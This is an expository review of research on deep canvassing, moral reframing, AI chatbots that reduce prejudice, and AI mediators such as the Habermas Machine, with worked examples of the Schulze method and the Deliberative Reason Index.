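
*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes a script about unauthorized immigrants that canvassers used in Tennessee and California in 2018. The canvasser first asks the voter what she thinks of a policy and what considerations she sees on each side. The two then talk about immigrants they know, or about the canvasser's own life if he is an immigrant.

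The training emphasised the next part most, in which the canvasser asks about a time someone showed the voter compassion when she really needed it. If she says something hostile about immigrants, he keeps asking about her experience without criticising her. His questions are meant to lead her to say aloud what her story implies about how to treat immigrants. He then addresses common misconceptions and explains why he supports the policy. He finishes by asking whether the conversation changed her view, and why.

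The campaigners had spent about six weeks testing prompts on other voters. They dropped a question about a time when the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because canvassers felt it produced less understanding of immigrants' experience. So the campaigners chose the script to move people in one direction, whereas an advisory board checks a Deliberative Poll's briefing for balance.

### Three months in Miami

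Broockman and Kalla (2016) recruited registered voters by mail for what looked like an unrelated online survey. They randomly assigned 1,825 of them to a conversation about transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling. Because canvassers visited both groups, the researchers could limit the comparison to the 501 people who came to the door. They then surveyed these people four times over three months, hiding the relevant questions among dozens of others.

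The conversations raised ratings of transgender people by about 10 points on a feeling thermometer. By comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months and did not depend on whether the canvasser was transgender.

The results on policy were less straightforward. Miami-Dade County had just banned discrimination against transgender people, and in the first two follow-ups the canvassed and placebo groups supported the law equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question. The canvassed group was then 0.36 points more supportive than the placebo group on a scale from −3 to +3. People who felt more warmly towards transgender people had needed to know whom the law protected before those feelings could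 affect their answer.

The researchers also showed everyone an attack advertisement from a real campaign against such laws. Support fell in both groups but remained 0.40 points higher in the canvassed group. By the last survey, the advertisement's effect had worn off and the gap was 0.30 points.

### Taking out the stories

The Miami conversation contained a definition, a video, arguments and stories, and any of these could have caused the change. In their immigration experiment, Kalla and Broockman therefore compared the full conversation with one that left out the stories but kept the arguments and the correction of misconceptions. They ran two more experiments on attitudes towards transgender people. The table gives the effects as d, the difference from the placebo group in standard deviations, averaged over the follow-up surveys.

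| Conversation | d | Last survey |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Immigrants, with stories | 0.08 | About 4.5 months |
| Immigrants, without stories | 0.02 (not significant) | About 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, personal stories and a video | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, video story only | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, personal stories by phone | 0.04 | 1 month |

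These effects are small. A d of 0.08 would move someone from the middle of the placebo group to about the 53rd percentile. In the immigration experiment, people strongly supported 33 percent of the pro-immigrant policies after the full conversation, compared with 29 percent in the placebo group. The figures include people who opened the door and then declined to talk, so the effect on those who did talk was somewhat larger (0.12).

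The difference between the two immigration conversations is the best evidence that the stories matter. It also makes it less likely that voters were just giving the answers they thought researchers wanted, because the arguments alone should have prompted the same answers. The full conversation averaged 11 minutes and the shorter one 5, so time could explain part of the difference, although longer conversations did no better in the next experiment. In that experiment, a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to keep her out of the women's toilet worked about as well whether or not voters told their own stories. People apparently don't need to draw a parallel with their own lives, though the estimates are too rough to rule out some benefit.

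Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, followed this up by separating three kinds of story. The evidence favoured "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the outgroup. They also found that such stories affected several psychological processes known to reduce prejudice. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) uses this study as an example in a critique of treating such effects as evidence of how an intervention works, since a story might increase both empathy and support for immigrants without the empathy causing the support.

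Canvassers have since tried harder subjects. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), by Brock-Petroshius and Gilens, reports a placebo-controlled experiment on incarceration. They conclude that canvassers can talk openly about racism and still build support for racial equity policies, which earlier studies had given little reason to expect. They also caution that deep canvassing is "not a panacea".

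Effects this durable are rare. After America in One Room, most of the shift in policy attitudes had disappeared within ten months. But lasting changes don't necessarily bring people's views closer together. The Miami conversations shifted the views of both Democrats and Republicans, and the effects of the immigration conversations showed few clear differences between kinds of voter, so the gaps between these groups may have stayed much the same.

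Canvassers also hear stories, and Kalla and Broockman argue in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* that trying to persuade voters with opposing views can make activists less hostile to the other side. They studied activists who did this in three campaigns.

### One policy, two arguments

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appeal to the listener's moral concerns instead of one's own. Here are two arguments for the same wind farm:

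- Smoke from coal plants makes children ill, and poor families live closest to them. A wind farm would protect people who can't protect themselves.
- A proud country shouldn't depend on foreign fuel. A wind farm would keep our lights on with our own wind and our own workers.

The first appeals to care and fairness, which American liberals tend to emphasise. The second appeals to loyalty. Conservatives tend to emphasise loyalty, authority and purity more than liberals do.

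Suppose Dan puts a weight of 0.5 on cost, 0.1 on the environment and 0.4 on his country's strength. He believes the wind farm would score −0.3 on cost and +0.6 on the environment, and he has never connected it with national strength. His support is 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.09, so he opposes it. Even if someone convinces him that it deserves the maximum environmental score (+1), he stays opposed, at −0.05. But if the second argument persuades him that it would make his country somewhat stronger (+0.5), his support rises to +0.11.

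Dan now agrees with Ben, who gives the environment a weight of 0.7 and cost 0.3, though neither has changed his weights. If the next proposal is to import wind power at the same cost and with the same environmental benefit, Ben will support it just as much. Dan, who thinks relying on foreigners would weaken the country (−0.5), will oppose it at −0.29.

### Does matching the listener's values help?

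Feinberg and Willer (2012) found that an environmental message about purity and contamination largely removed the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. In later experiments, they gave people short articles and asked for their opinions on five-point scales. Conservatives rated Barack Obama's health insurance law 0.38 points higher after reading that uninsured people spread disease than after reading that health care is a right. Liberals supported military spending 0.52 points more after reading that the military helps poor people get ahead than after reading praise of national unity and greatness.

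People rarely argue this way unprompted. When the researchers asked 93 liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to accept same-sex marriage, 74 percent appealed to liberal values and 9 percent to conservative ones.

The "conservatives" in the health insurance experiment weren't very conservative. The estimate is for someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, or about 4.7 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. Reframing may be easier with people like that than with committed opponents.

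Research on matching in general is encouraging. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) combined 702 experiments on fitting messages to people's goals, needs or values, and found that matched messages were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.20. Recent tests on climate change, which was the original success story, have gone worse:

- Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, tried to replicate *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, a 2016 study of environmental appeals to conservative values. In two studies, such appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives.
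- *Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024) reports an experiment with 715 Americans in which matching the moral frame did not increase support for climate policy. A mismatch did make people rate the message as less effective.
- Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but their effects hardly differed by party, as they should have if messages work by fitting one side's values. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* adds that none of them increased donations.

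These failures may arise partly because researchers guess people's values from their politics. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked 3,455 people directly and found that most liberals and most conservatives put care and compassion first. Messages that matched a person's actual top value helped modestly across the political spectrum, but messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives.

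Concern about climate change remains polarised even though most liberals and conservatives share a top value, an apparent sign of convergence. Two people can both put compassion first and still differ in how much it outweighs their other values, whom it covers, and what they think a carbon tax would do.

Canvassers can avoid guessing a voter's moral values by listening first. In *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla, Levine and Broockman report an experiment with Planned Parenthood of Northern New England in which 52 canvassers talked to voters about abortion, listened for the moral values each voter expressed, and fitted their case to those values. Among the 1,034 voters in the study, the conversations greatly increased interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed policy attitudes. An earlier study of long conversations about abortion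 had found no effect on attitudes. The reframing may explain the difference, but the two campaigns could have differed in other ways, and people who became keener to act may already have agreed with the canvasser.

### Chatbots in the canvasser's place

Training canvassers is expensive, so researchers have started giving canvassing scripts to language models. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an AI about immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice (d = −0.12) and increased support for pro-immigrant policies (d = 0.14). Five weeks later, close to the 2024 election, the reduction in prejudice was still detectable, at about 2.6 points out of 100. An earlier version, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that the remaining effects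 were 30 to 40 percent of their original size.

In the transcripts, attitudes changed most when the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted to having none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges of pure information did not predict change. This again suggests that stories matter, but participants were not randomly assigned to these patterns, and people who readily admit inexperience may be easier to persuade.

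Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, combined the canvasser's script with moral reframing. In November 2024, 2,877 Americans filled in a questionnaire about their moral values. Half of them then discussed transgender rights with GPT-4o, which adapted its arguments to their answers. Immediately afterwards, they rated transgender people about 4 points higher on a feeling thermometer than the other half, who had no conversation. A week later, the difference was under 2 points and no longer significant.

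The effects faded unevenly, though. By the researchers' most heavily adjusted estimates, the effect on willingness to act fell from 0.23 to 0.04 after a week, but the effect on agreement with statements about transgender rights barely changed (from 0.088 to 0.087). The 0.087 was not significant either, because more than half of the participants had dropped out. The experiment also had no comparison chatbot that ignored people's values, so it can't show whether the matching helped.

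One sample conversation shows that a shared value may do little to resolve a disagreement. A participant said that everyone should be treated equally. The chatbot replied that transgender people can legally be denied services in many places, and asked about policies to guarantee everyone the same protections. The participant answered that everyone should be equal "under existing laws". Both appealed to fairness but drew different conclusions.

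Dropout was also a problem in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a social media chatbot that sent pre-written messages based on the original canvassing scripts. The chatbot was estimated to reduce prejudice against transgender people, but people dropped out of the compared groups at different rates. When the researchers allowed for this, the range of possible effects included zero.

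The effects of AI conversations designed purely to persuade fade at a similar rate to those of Costello's conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of British adults, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. The effects of human canvassing seem to last longer, since the immigration conversations' effect on policy attitudes fell from 0.11 in the first survey to 0.08 after three to six months. But that first survey began four days after the visit, when any quick fading had already happened, and voters thought the survey had nothing to do with the canvassers. The AI studies took their first measurement straight after the conversation.

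### What changed in the listener

Reframing probably doesn't change a person's values. In the experiment on military spending, liberals who read about opportunities for poor people came to see the military as an institution that promotes fairness, and this belief statistically accounted for their greater support. They already cared about fairness, and the article changed what they believed about the military.

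The effect of exchanging stories is harder to interpret. A voter who remembers a neighbour's kindness may already have believed that people in need deserve compassion, but not applied that belief to immigrants. Or she may come to see immigrants as part of "us" and start to care about their welfare for its own sake, which would be a narrow change in values. Kalla and Broockman say that the canvassers wanted to make inclusive values more salient, which fits the first reading better, but the researchers also say that their experiments can't isolate the mechanism. The largest effect in their immigration survey was on a question about compassion, not on any specific policy. Canvassers had spent much of the conversation on compassion, so the effect could reflect a lasting reminder or a real shift in priorities.

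Warmer feelings can also come from corrected beliefs. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested ten-minute conversations with a chatbot that speaks for the other party, on the theory that an accurate portrayal would contradict exaggerated stereotypes. Someone who gives up such a stereotype can dislike her opponents less without coming to value anything new.

Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by asking about matters the conversation never touched. They could also state each policy's consequences in full before asking people to choose, so that different beliefs about those consequences can't explain different choices. For a conversation about immigrants, the predictions would be roughly as follows.

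| What the conversation did | Other policies on immigrants | Attitudes to other groups | Choices with stated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked an old value to one policy | No change | No change | No change |
| Made immigrants count as "us" | More supportive | No change | More weight on immigrants' welfare |
| Made compassion matter more in general | More supportive | Kinder | More weight on anyone in need |

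Kalla and Broockman found changes across sets of questions about policy and prejudice, which counts against the first row for story exchange. Their measures covered only one outgroup at a time, so the results can't distinguish the second row from the third.

Even if canvassing clearly changed how much weight people give their values, reflection might not have caused the change. Broockman and Kalla first suggested that the effects of the Miami conversations lasted because the conversations made people think hard. Their later work draws on research which found that stories persuade partly because absorbed listeners argue back less. If that is how canvassing works, the voter has not moved towards what she would think after weighing everything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that machines are now better than skilled people at this kind of persuasion, so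 a change of mind may be better evidence of the persuader's skill than of the listener's considered values.

Persuasion can also be used to bring opposing camps closer together. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and that the effect lasted a month. But if a designer chooses the position on which the two camps converge, the result is weak evidence that they would have converged there on their own. A better test would send equally skilled canvassers from both sides to the same voters, in random order, and check whether voters who started far apart now make the same trade-offs.

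## The Habermas Machine and other AI mediators

An AI mediator reads what the members of a group think about a question and writes a statement they may all be willing to endorse. A canvasser, by contrast, tries to move people towards a position chosen in advance, and the automated moderator in Meta's forums only kept order while people talked. The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

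That proposal is close to the hope that values converge on reflection. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported experiments with the system involving 5,734 people in the UK, many of whom ended up less divided than they began. These results are less encouraging than they first look, because people can endorse a statement for several reasons, most of them unrelated to shared values.

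### From five opinions to one statement

Groups usually had five members, who worked online and in private. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member writes a short paragraph (65 words on average) on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually with reasons.
2. The system produces several group statements. Members rate and rank them, and the one with the best combined ranking goes back to the group.
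3. Each member writes a critique of that statement.
4. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and members rate and rank these too.
5. Members choose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

Members also used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed with a fixed position on each issue, before the first question and after the last.

Two language models produce each statement. The first drafts 16 candidates. The second is much smaller and predicts how each member would rank them, given what she has written. The developers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, which they broke down into pairs. For each person, the model gives every statement a score, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

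P(she prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, it predicts a 73 percent chance that a participant prefers A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices.

The system then simulates an election using the predicted rankings and keeps only the winning statement. It repeats this to produce the handful of statements that members see. Both the simulated election and the real vote use the Schulze method, a way of combining rankings.

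Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have written about the wind farm, and the model has drafted three statements: build all of it, build half of it, and build none of it. The predicted rankings are as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nothing | Half | All |
| Ben | All | Half | Nothing |
| Cara | Half | All | Nothing |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices produces a tie. The Schulze method compares the statements two at a time. Ann and Cara prefer "half" to "all", and Ben and Cara prefer "half" to "nothing". "Half" wins because it beats each of the other statements by two votes to one.

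If majorities form a cycle, the method also compares chains of pairwise wins, counting each chain as only as strong as its weakest win. It prevents near-duplicates, which a language model easily produces, from splitting the vote. Three slightly different versions of "build half", for example, could not divide support and let "build all" win.

Ann still wants no wind farm after this election. The procedure found the position that a majority preferred to each rival, and nobody had to change her mind. The result also depends on what the model drafted, since "all" would have won if the model had never written "half". Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, describe this as a new form of agenda control. Their method builds fairness into the writing by searching for the text that best suits the least satisfied member. In simulations,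 that member did better under this method than under several alternatives, including the Habermas Machine.

### Preferences, divisions and minorities

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words on average against 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators weren't professionals, so a skilled mediator might have done better.

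In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the statement revised in response to critiques over the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. To check whether people just liked whatever came second, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements were written without using the critiques. Participants ranked those lower.

The researchers measured "group agreement" as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. Across the three sets of groups, this measure rose by 6 to 9 points. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent.

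These changes are smaller than they sound. When one person moves from the minority to the majority, the group's score rises by 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points is equivalent to one person switching in every fifth group, or about one participant in 25 per question. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30 percent of rounds and not changing in 60 percent.

Still, the machine seems to have caused the rise. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and group agreement did not change. They also answered the survey twice, so panel conditioning, which can explain most of the convergence in Meta's forums, doesn't explain the rise. But these groups skipped the critique stage, so they spent less effort on each question. Groups with human mediators skipped it too, and in an exploratory analysis, they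 converged about as much as the machine's groups when the human's statement had won. Perhaps reading a good joint statement brings people closer, whoever wrote it.

To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used software to convert each text into a list of 768 numbers, and placed each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the position of the group's statement. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so their critiques moved the text towards their views. The participants' own opinions moved towards the majority, which grew in about 30 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

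### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most of these participants came from a crowdsourcing site. In April and May 2023, the researchers also recruited 200 people who mirrored the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Group agreement rose by a similar amount, and on five of the nine questions, opinion across the groups moved in a common direction.

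| Position | Agreed before (%) | Agreed after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75 | 80 |

Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but the change in ratings was not significant.

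This is the paper's most interesting result on convergence. Members of a group can agree just because they want to settle on something, but that desire wouldn't make separate groups move the same way. The shifts also don't all favour one political side. But the analysis was exploratory, and the evidence for the last three shifts in the table is weak. The assembly also heard no experts, so the participants can't have been responding to vetted facts.

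The same model wrote the statements for every group. If it leaned towards letting in more asylum seekers, it could have nudged every group in that direction. Tessler and colleagues tested this by checking whether groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" also shifted further. The link was positive but not significant (p = 0.15), and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect. A lean that was the same in every group would also hardly show up in a comparison between groups.

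### What endorsement can mean

Suppose Ann rates "build half" highly. She may like how it is written, read it as promising less than it does, or see it as the best deal available. The text may also have persuaded her, or she may have reconsidered her views on wind farms. Testing each explanation requires a different measurement.

| Why people endorse a statement | What would reveal it | Evidence so far |
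|---|---|---|
| Better wording | Ratings of one position written in several ways | Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer than people's, but positions and wording varied together |
| Vagueness | Asking supporters what the statement commits them to | Scores by AI judges on a similar system |
| A compromise | Opinions that stay put while people rank the statement above its rivals | Rankings, plus participants' own reports of whether they had changed |
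| Influence by the text | Randomly giving groups statements that lean different ways | A correlation between lean and shift |
| Changed minds | Private ratings before, after and some weeks later, with a comparison group | Ratings before and just after, with a comparison group |

Some of the endorsement must come from the first three. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. They reported no change of view in 60 percent of rounds, so in at least 27 percent they must have preferred the group's statement without reporting a change of view. Compromise is a plausible reason, because 96 percent of the statements fell within the range of the members' opinions on the scale from "disagree" to "agree".

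Vagueness is harder to rule out, because a procedure that rewards endorsement doesn't penalize it. The model could add a fourth statement to the wind farm election, such as "Our energy should be clean and affordable." Ann, Ben and Cara could all rank it first, and it would then win every comparison by three votes to none, even though it doesn't address whether to build anything.

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers that would win as much support as possible from 90 people who had been interviewed. A language model predicted that support from the interview transcripts. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while the others saw only the distribution of predicted support.

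Both groups of students raised predicted support from about 50 percent to between 70 and 75. Students who couldn't hear the reasons wrote statements that scored lower for quality (0.35 against 0.46), mainly because they acknowledged fewer points of view. One of them described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Ravi and colleagues conclude that a statement can be popular without being good, and add that people may support a popular policy for incompatible reasons. The study was small and nobody voted. The two groups' statements were also about equally specific, so the evidence on vagueness comes mostly from interviews with the students.

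Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off more directly in *HABERMOLT*. On their platform, an AI agent interviews each user and then deliberates in the user's place, and the same Schulze method combines the agents' rankings. They compared ten ways of writing a joint statement. Two AI judges rated how easily someone could act on the results, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The platform's own method represented users best but scored only 2.2 and 1.5, while a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

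Low and colleagues explain that a statement close to everyone's views has to stay near what they already share. But their two judges disagreed about how much support a statement loses by being specific. One judged that the specific version suited users better than a plain baseline statement 26 percent of the time, and the other put it at 87 percent. It would be better to ask the users. Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators, which counts against the idea that people prefer its statements only because they are vague.

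Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the initial views of others in their group. The statement may have persuaded them, or people who were already moving may have liked it more. These two explanations are the hardest to tell apart. AI systems can persuade people one to one, perhaps even about moral values, and a statement written on behalf of the whole group may be more persuasive still. Giving similar groups statements with different slants would resolve much of the uncertainty.

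Even a clear change of mind would not show that values had converged, because the before-and-after ratings covered only policy questions such as prisons, wages and asylum. The researchers did not ask participants how they weigh one concern against another.

### Why it matters that nobody talked

Participants never spoke or wrote to one another. Professional mediators call this a caucus, in which the mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

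The caucus arrangement makes politeness a less likely explanation for the rise in agreement. People who deliberate in a hotel meeting room may come to agree just to get along with the others at the table. In a caucus, participants don't have to face their opponents, and nobody knows who wrote what.

However, the participants did very little of what Habermas had in mind. Nobody had to answer an objection or ask an opponent what she meant, and nobody heard anyone's story at first hand, although such stories seem to account for much of the effect of deep canvassing. Participants learned what the others thought only from a text written by a model, so they never saw any argument it left out, even one that would have changed their minds. The results are therefore some evidence of how people respond to a skilful summary of their group's opinions, but much weaker evidence of what happens when opponents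 reason together.

Statements of this kind also reveal where the group stands, which moderators in Deliberative Polls try to keep hidden. A statement that begins "most of us believe" encourages readers to move towards the majority. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people who read each other's paragraphs could also have worked out the majority view, and they did not converge. But people may find it easier to resist the views of four separate strangers than a single text presented as the view of all four.

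### The critics and the developers

Several political theorists object to the machine's purpose more than to its performance. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but doubts whether a system that generates consensus produces the right kind of agreement. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe points out that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Habermas treated consensus as something the right kind of discussion presupposes. On this reading, a system trained to maximise endorsement aims directly at a result that has little value unless people reach it by giving each other reasons.

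Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design "relegates humans to a secondary role". Oleart and Palomo Hernández, in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), make a broader political argument that doesn't depend on the quality of the machine's statements. They think offering technology as a fix for the problems of citizens' assemblies takes the politics out of them and distracts from whether small selected groups are a good model of democracy. They favor mass politics and collective actors instead.

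In January 2026 the developers took up several of the same worries, without naming these critics, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They concede that people who never meet may not build trust or empathy, and that it is an open question whether a proposal needs these to last. They also warn that in very large groups, optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". One remedy they suggest is to work in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would look for agreement at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters.

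Their most important clarification is that "common ground" means propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, not necessarily as deep personal beliefs. It can be a shared account of a disagreement, stating what the group agrees on and what it doesn't. They want people to treat the statements as proposals to amend or reject, with any binding decision coming later.

This is a sensible defence of the machine as a drafting tool. But if endorsing a statement means accepting it for the sake of the conversation, then a well-endorsed statement is not evidence that people believe it, let alone that they share the values behind it. At best, a statement that sets out what divides a group could help produce something like meta-agreement. Zaghouani would require every statement to include a line naming the value conflicts it leaves unresolved.

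Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, go further and argue that a group has no will independent of the procedure used to find it. In their view, a procedure can only produce more or less reasonable representations of that will, which can guide people but should not bind them. If they are right, two mediators could produce different statements from the same opinions without either one misrepresenting the group.

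### A chatbot that asks questions before people talk

Revel and Pénigaud also proposed a more modest role for AI, helping people reflect on their own views. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition.

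Everyone first read a short, neutral briefing. Some participants then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew, what they were only assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, alone. The rest watched an unrelated video. The groups then discussed the policy by text chat.

A language model scored the discussions on a standard quality index, which measures how well people give reasons, respect counterarguments and try to build consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and those that had written alone (d = 0.27). The gain came from groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone did not improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. That fits the theory that people reasoning alone mostly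 find arguments for what they already think.

The chatbot also affected when people changed their opinions. Li and colleagues report that opinions changed after reflection in the chatbot groups and after discussion in the others, but their data show some change at both stages in both conditions. On a seven-point scale, people who had used the chatbot moved 0.42 points on average during reflection and another 0.55 during discussion. Those who had watched the video moved 0.24 and then 0.70. The chatbot brought some of the change forward, but discussion still produced more of it. The video watchers' 0.24 is a useful measure of how much answers shift when people haven't been asked to think about anything.

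Total movement was nearly the same in all three conditions (0.73 for the chatbot, 0.76 for writing and 0.79 for the video). The average direction didn't differ either, which makes it less likely that the chatbot was steering people. The chatbot seems to have produced early some of the change that the discussion would have produced anyway. Similarly, more than half of the shift on climate change at Europolis came before the participants met.

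Opinions within groups also drew closer during the discussion. The distance between a group's two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. Each drop was significant, but that doesn't show that the drops differ from one another. Every group held a discussion, so the experiment can't show how much the distance would have shrunk if people had simply answered the survey again. Meta's control groups suggest that it would have shrunk somewhat.

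### Rules for a chatbot, chosen by vote

Some projects have used AI to collect principles instead of opinions on policy. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on each other's but cannot reply. Anthropic then trained a model on the most widely supported rules.

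Most of the proposals drew broad agreement, and the model trained on them showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was no less capable. But the software found two groups of voters with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers kept only proposals that both groups supported. They dropped, for example, one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

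The finished list therefore looks like a set of shared values partly because the researchers filtered out the disagreements. That was a reasonable way to write rules that most users could accept. But those two proposals were the ones that asked which value should take priority when two conflict, and the public list doesn't answer that question. The participants also didn't deliberate, so their votes can't show whether the two groups would have agreed after thinking longer.

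### The moral graph

The Meaning Alignment Institute, another non-profit, makes the bolder claim that people with different values can agree on which values are wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) described the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and tried it on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three divisive questions that somebody might ask ChatGPT, including a request for advice about an abortion.

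A chatbot first interviewed each participant about how to respond well in a given situation. It focused more on what a good adviser would pay attention to than on the right answer, and summarised the result as a "value". Participants then read short stories, written by a language model, about someone who had acted on one value and came to act on another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Where participants broadly agreed that she had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The network of arrows is called the moral graph, and the values that the arrows lead to count as the wisest for that situation. About 89 percent of participants considered the final graph fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

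This design comes closer than the others here to testing whether values converge, because it asks people directly about values, and about which values improve on others rather than which they prefer. But the question was how to advise a woman who is considering an abortion, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about abortion. A Catholic and an atheist may both think that a good adviser listens carefully and helps her find support. They could accept every arrow in the graph and still disagree about how much the foetus counts against the woman's own plans, because the arrows don't show how much weight each value should have when two conflict.

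The stories themselves may also influence participants' judgments, since a story in which someone leaves one value behind for another is already an argument for the second. Researchers could test this by giving other participants the same story in reverse and counting how many call that change wiser too. Participants can also agree that the woman in the story grew wiser without adopting the new value themselves. Only their own later choices could show whether they had adopted it.

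## Studies that measured values apart from policy opinions

Most deliberation studies record only policy attitudes, although three of the Texas polls also asked people to rank energy goals. A few researchers have measured something nearer to values, such as the considerations behind people's preferences, their judgments of right and wrong, or how much they care about rules compared with outcomes.

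### Whether reasons and preferences fit together

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after a forum, each participant sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue ("considerations") from "most agree" to "most disagree", then ranks a short list of policies.

The researchers compare every possible pair of participants. One correlation, r_c, records how similarly the two people sorted the considerations, and another, r_p, records how similarly they ranked the policies. Both run from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). If two people agree about policies exactly as much as they agree about considerations, the numbers are equal. Otherwise, the pair's inconsistency is its distance from the line on which they would be equal:

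d = |r_c − r_p| / √2

The researchers average these distances and rescale the result so that random answers score about 0 and more consistent groups score higher.

Suppose Ann and Ben sort the considerations in fairly similar ways but rank five options for the wind farm in nearly opposite orders. Here are two ways their weekend could end.

| | Considerations (r_c) | Policies (r_p) | Distance (d) |
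|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.5 | −0.7 | 0.85 |
| After, if they converge on policy | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| After, if they find that they disagree more deeply | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

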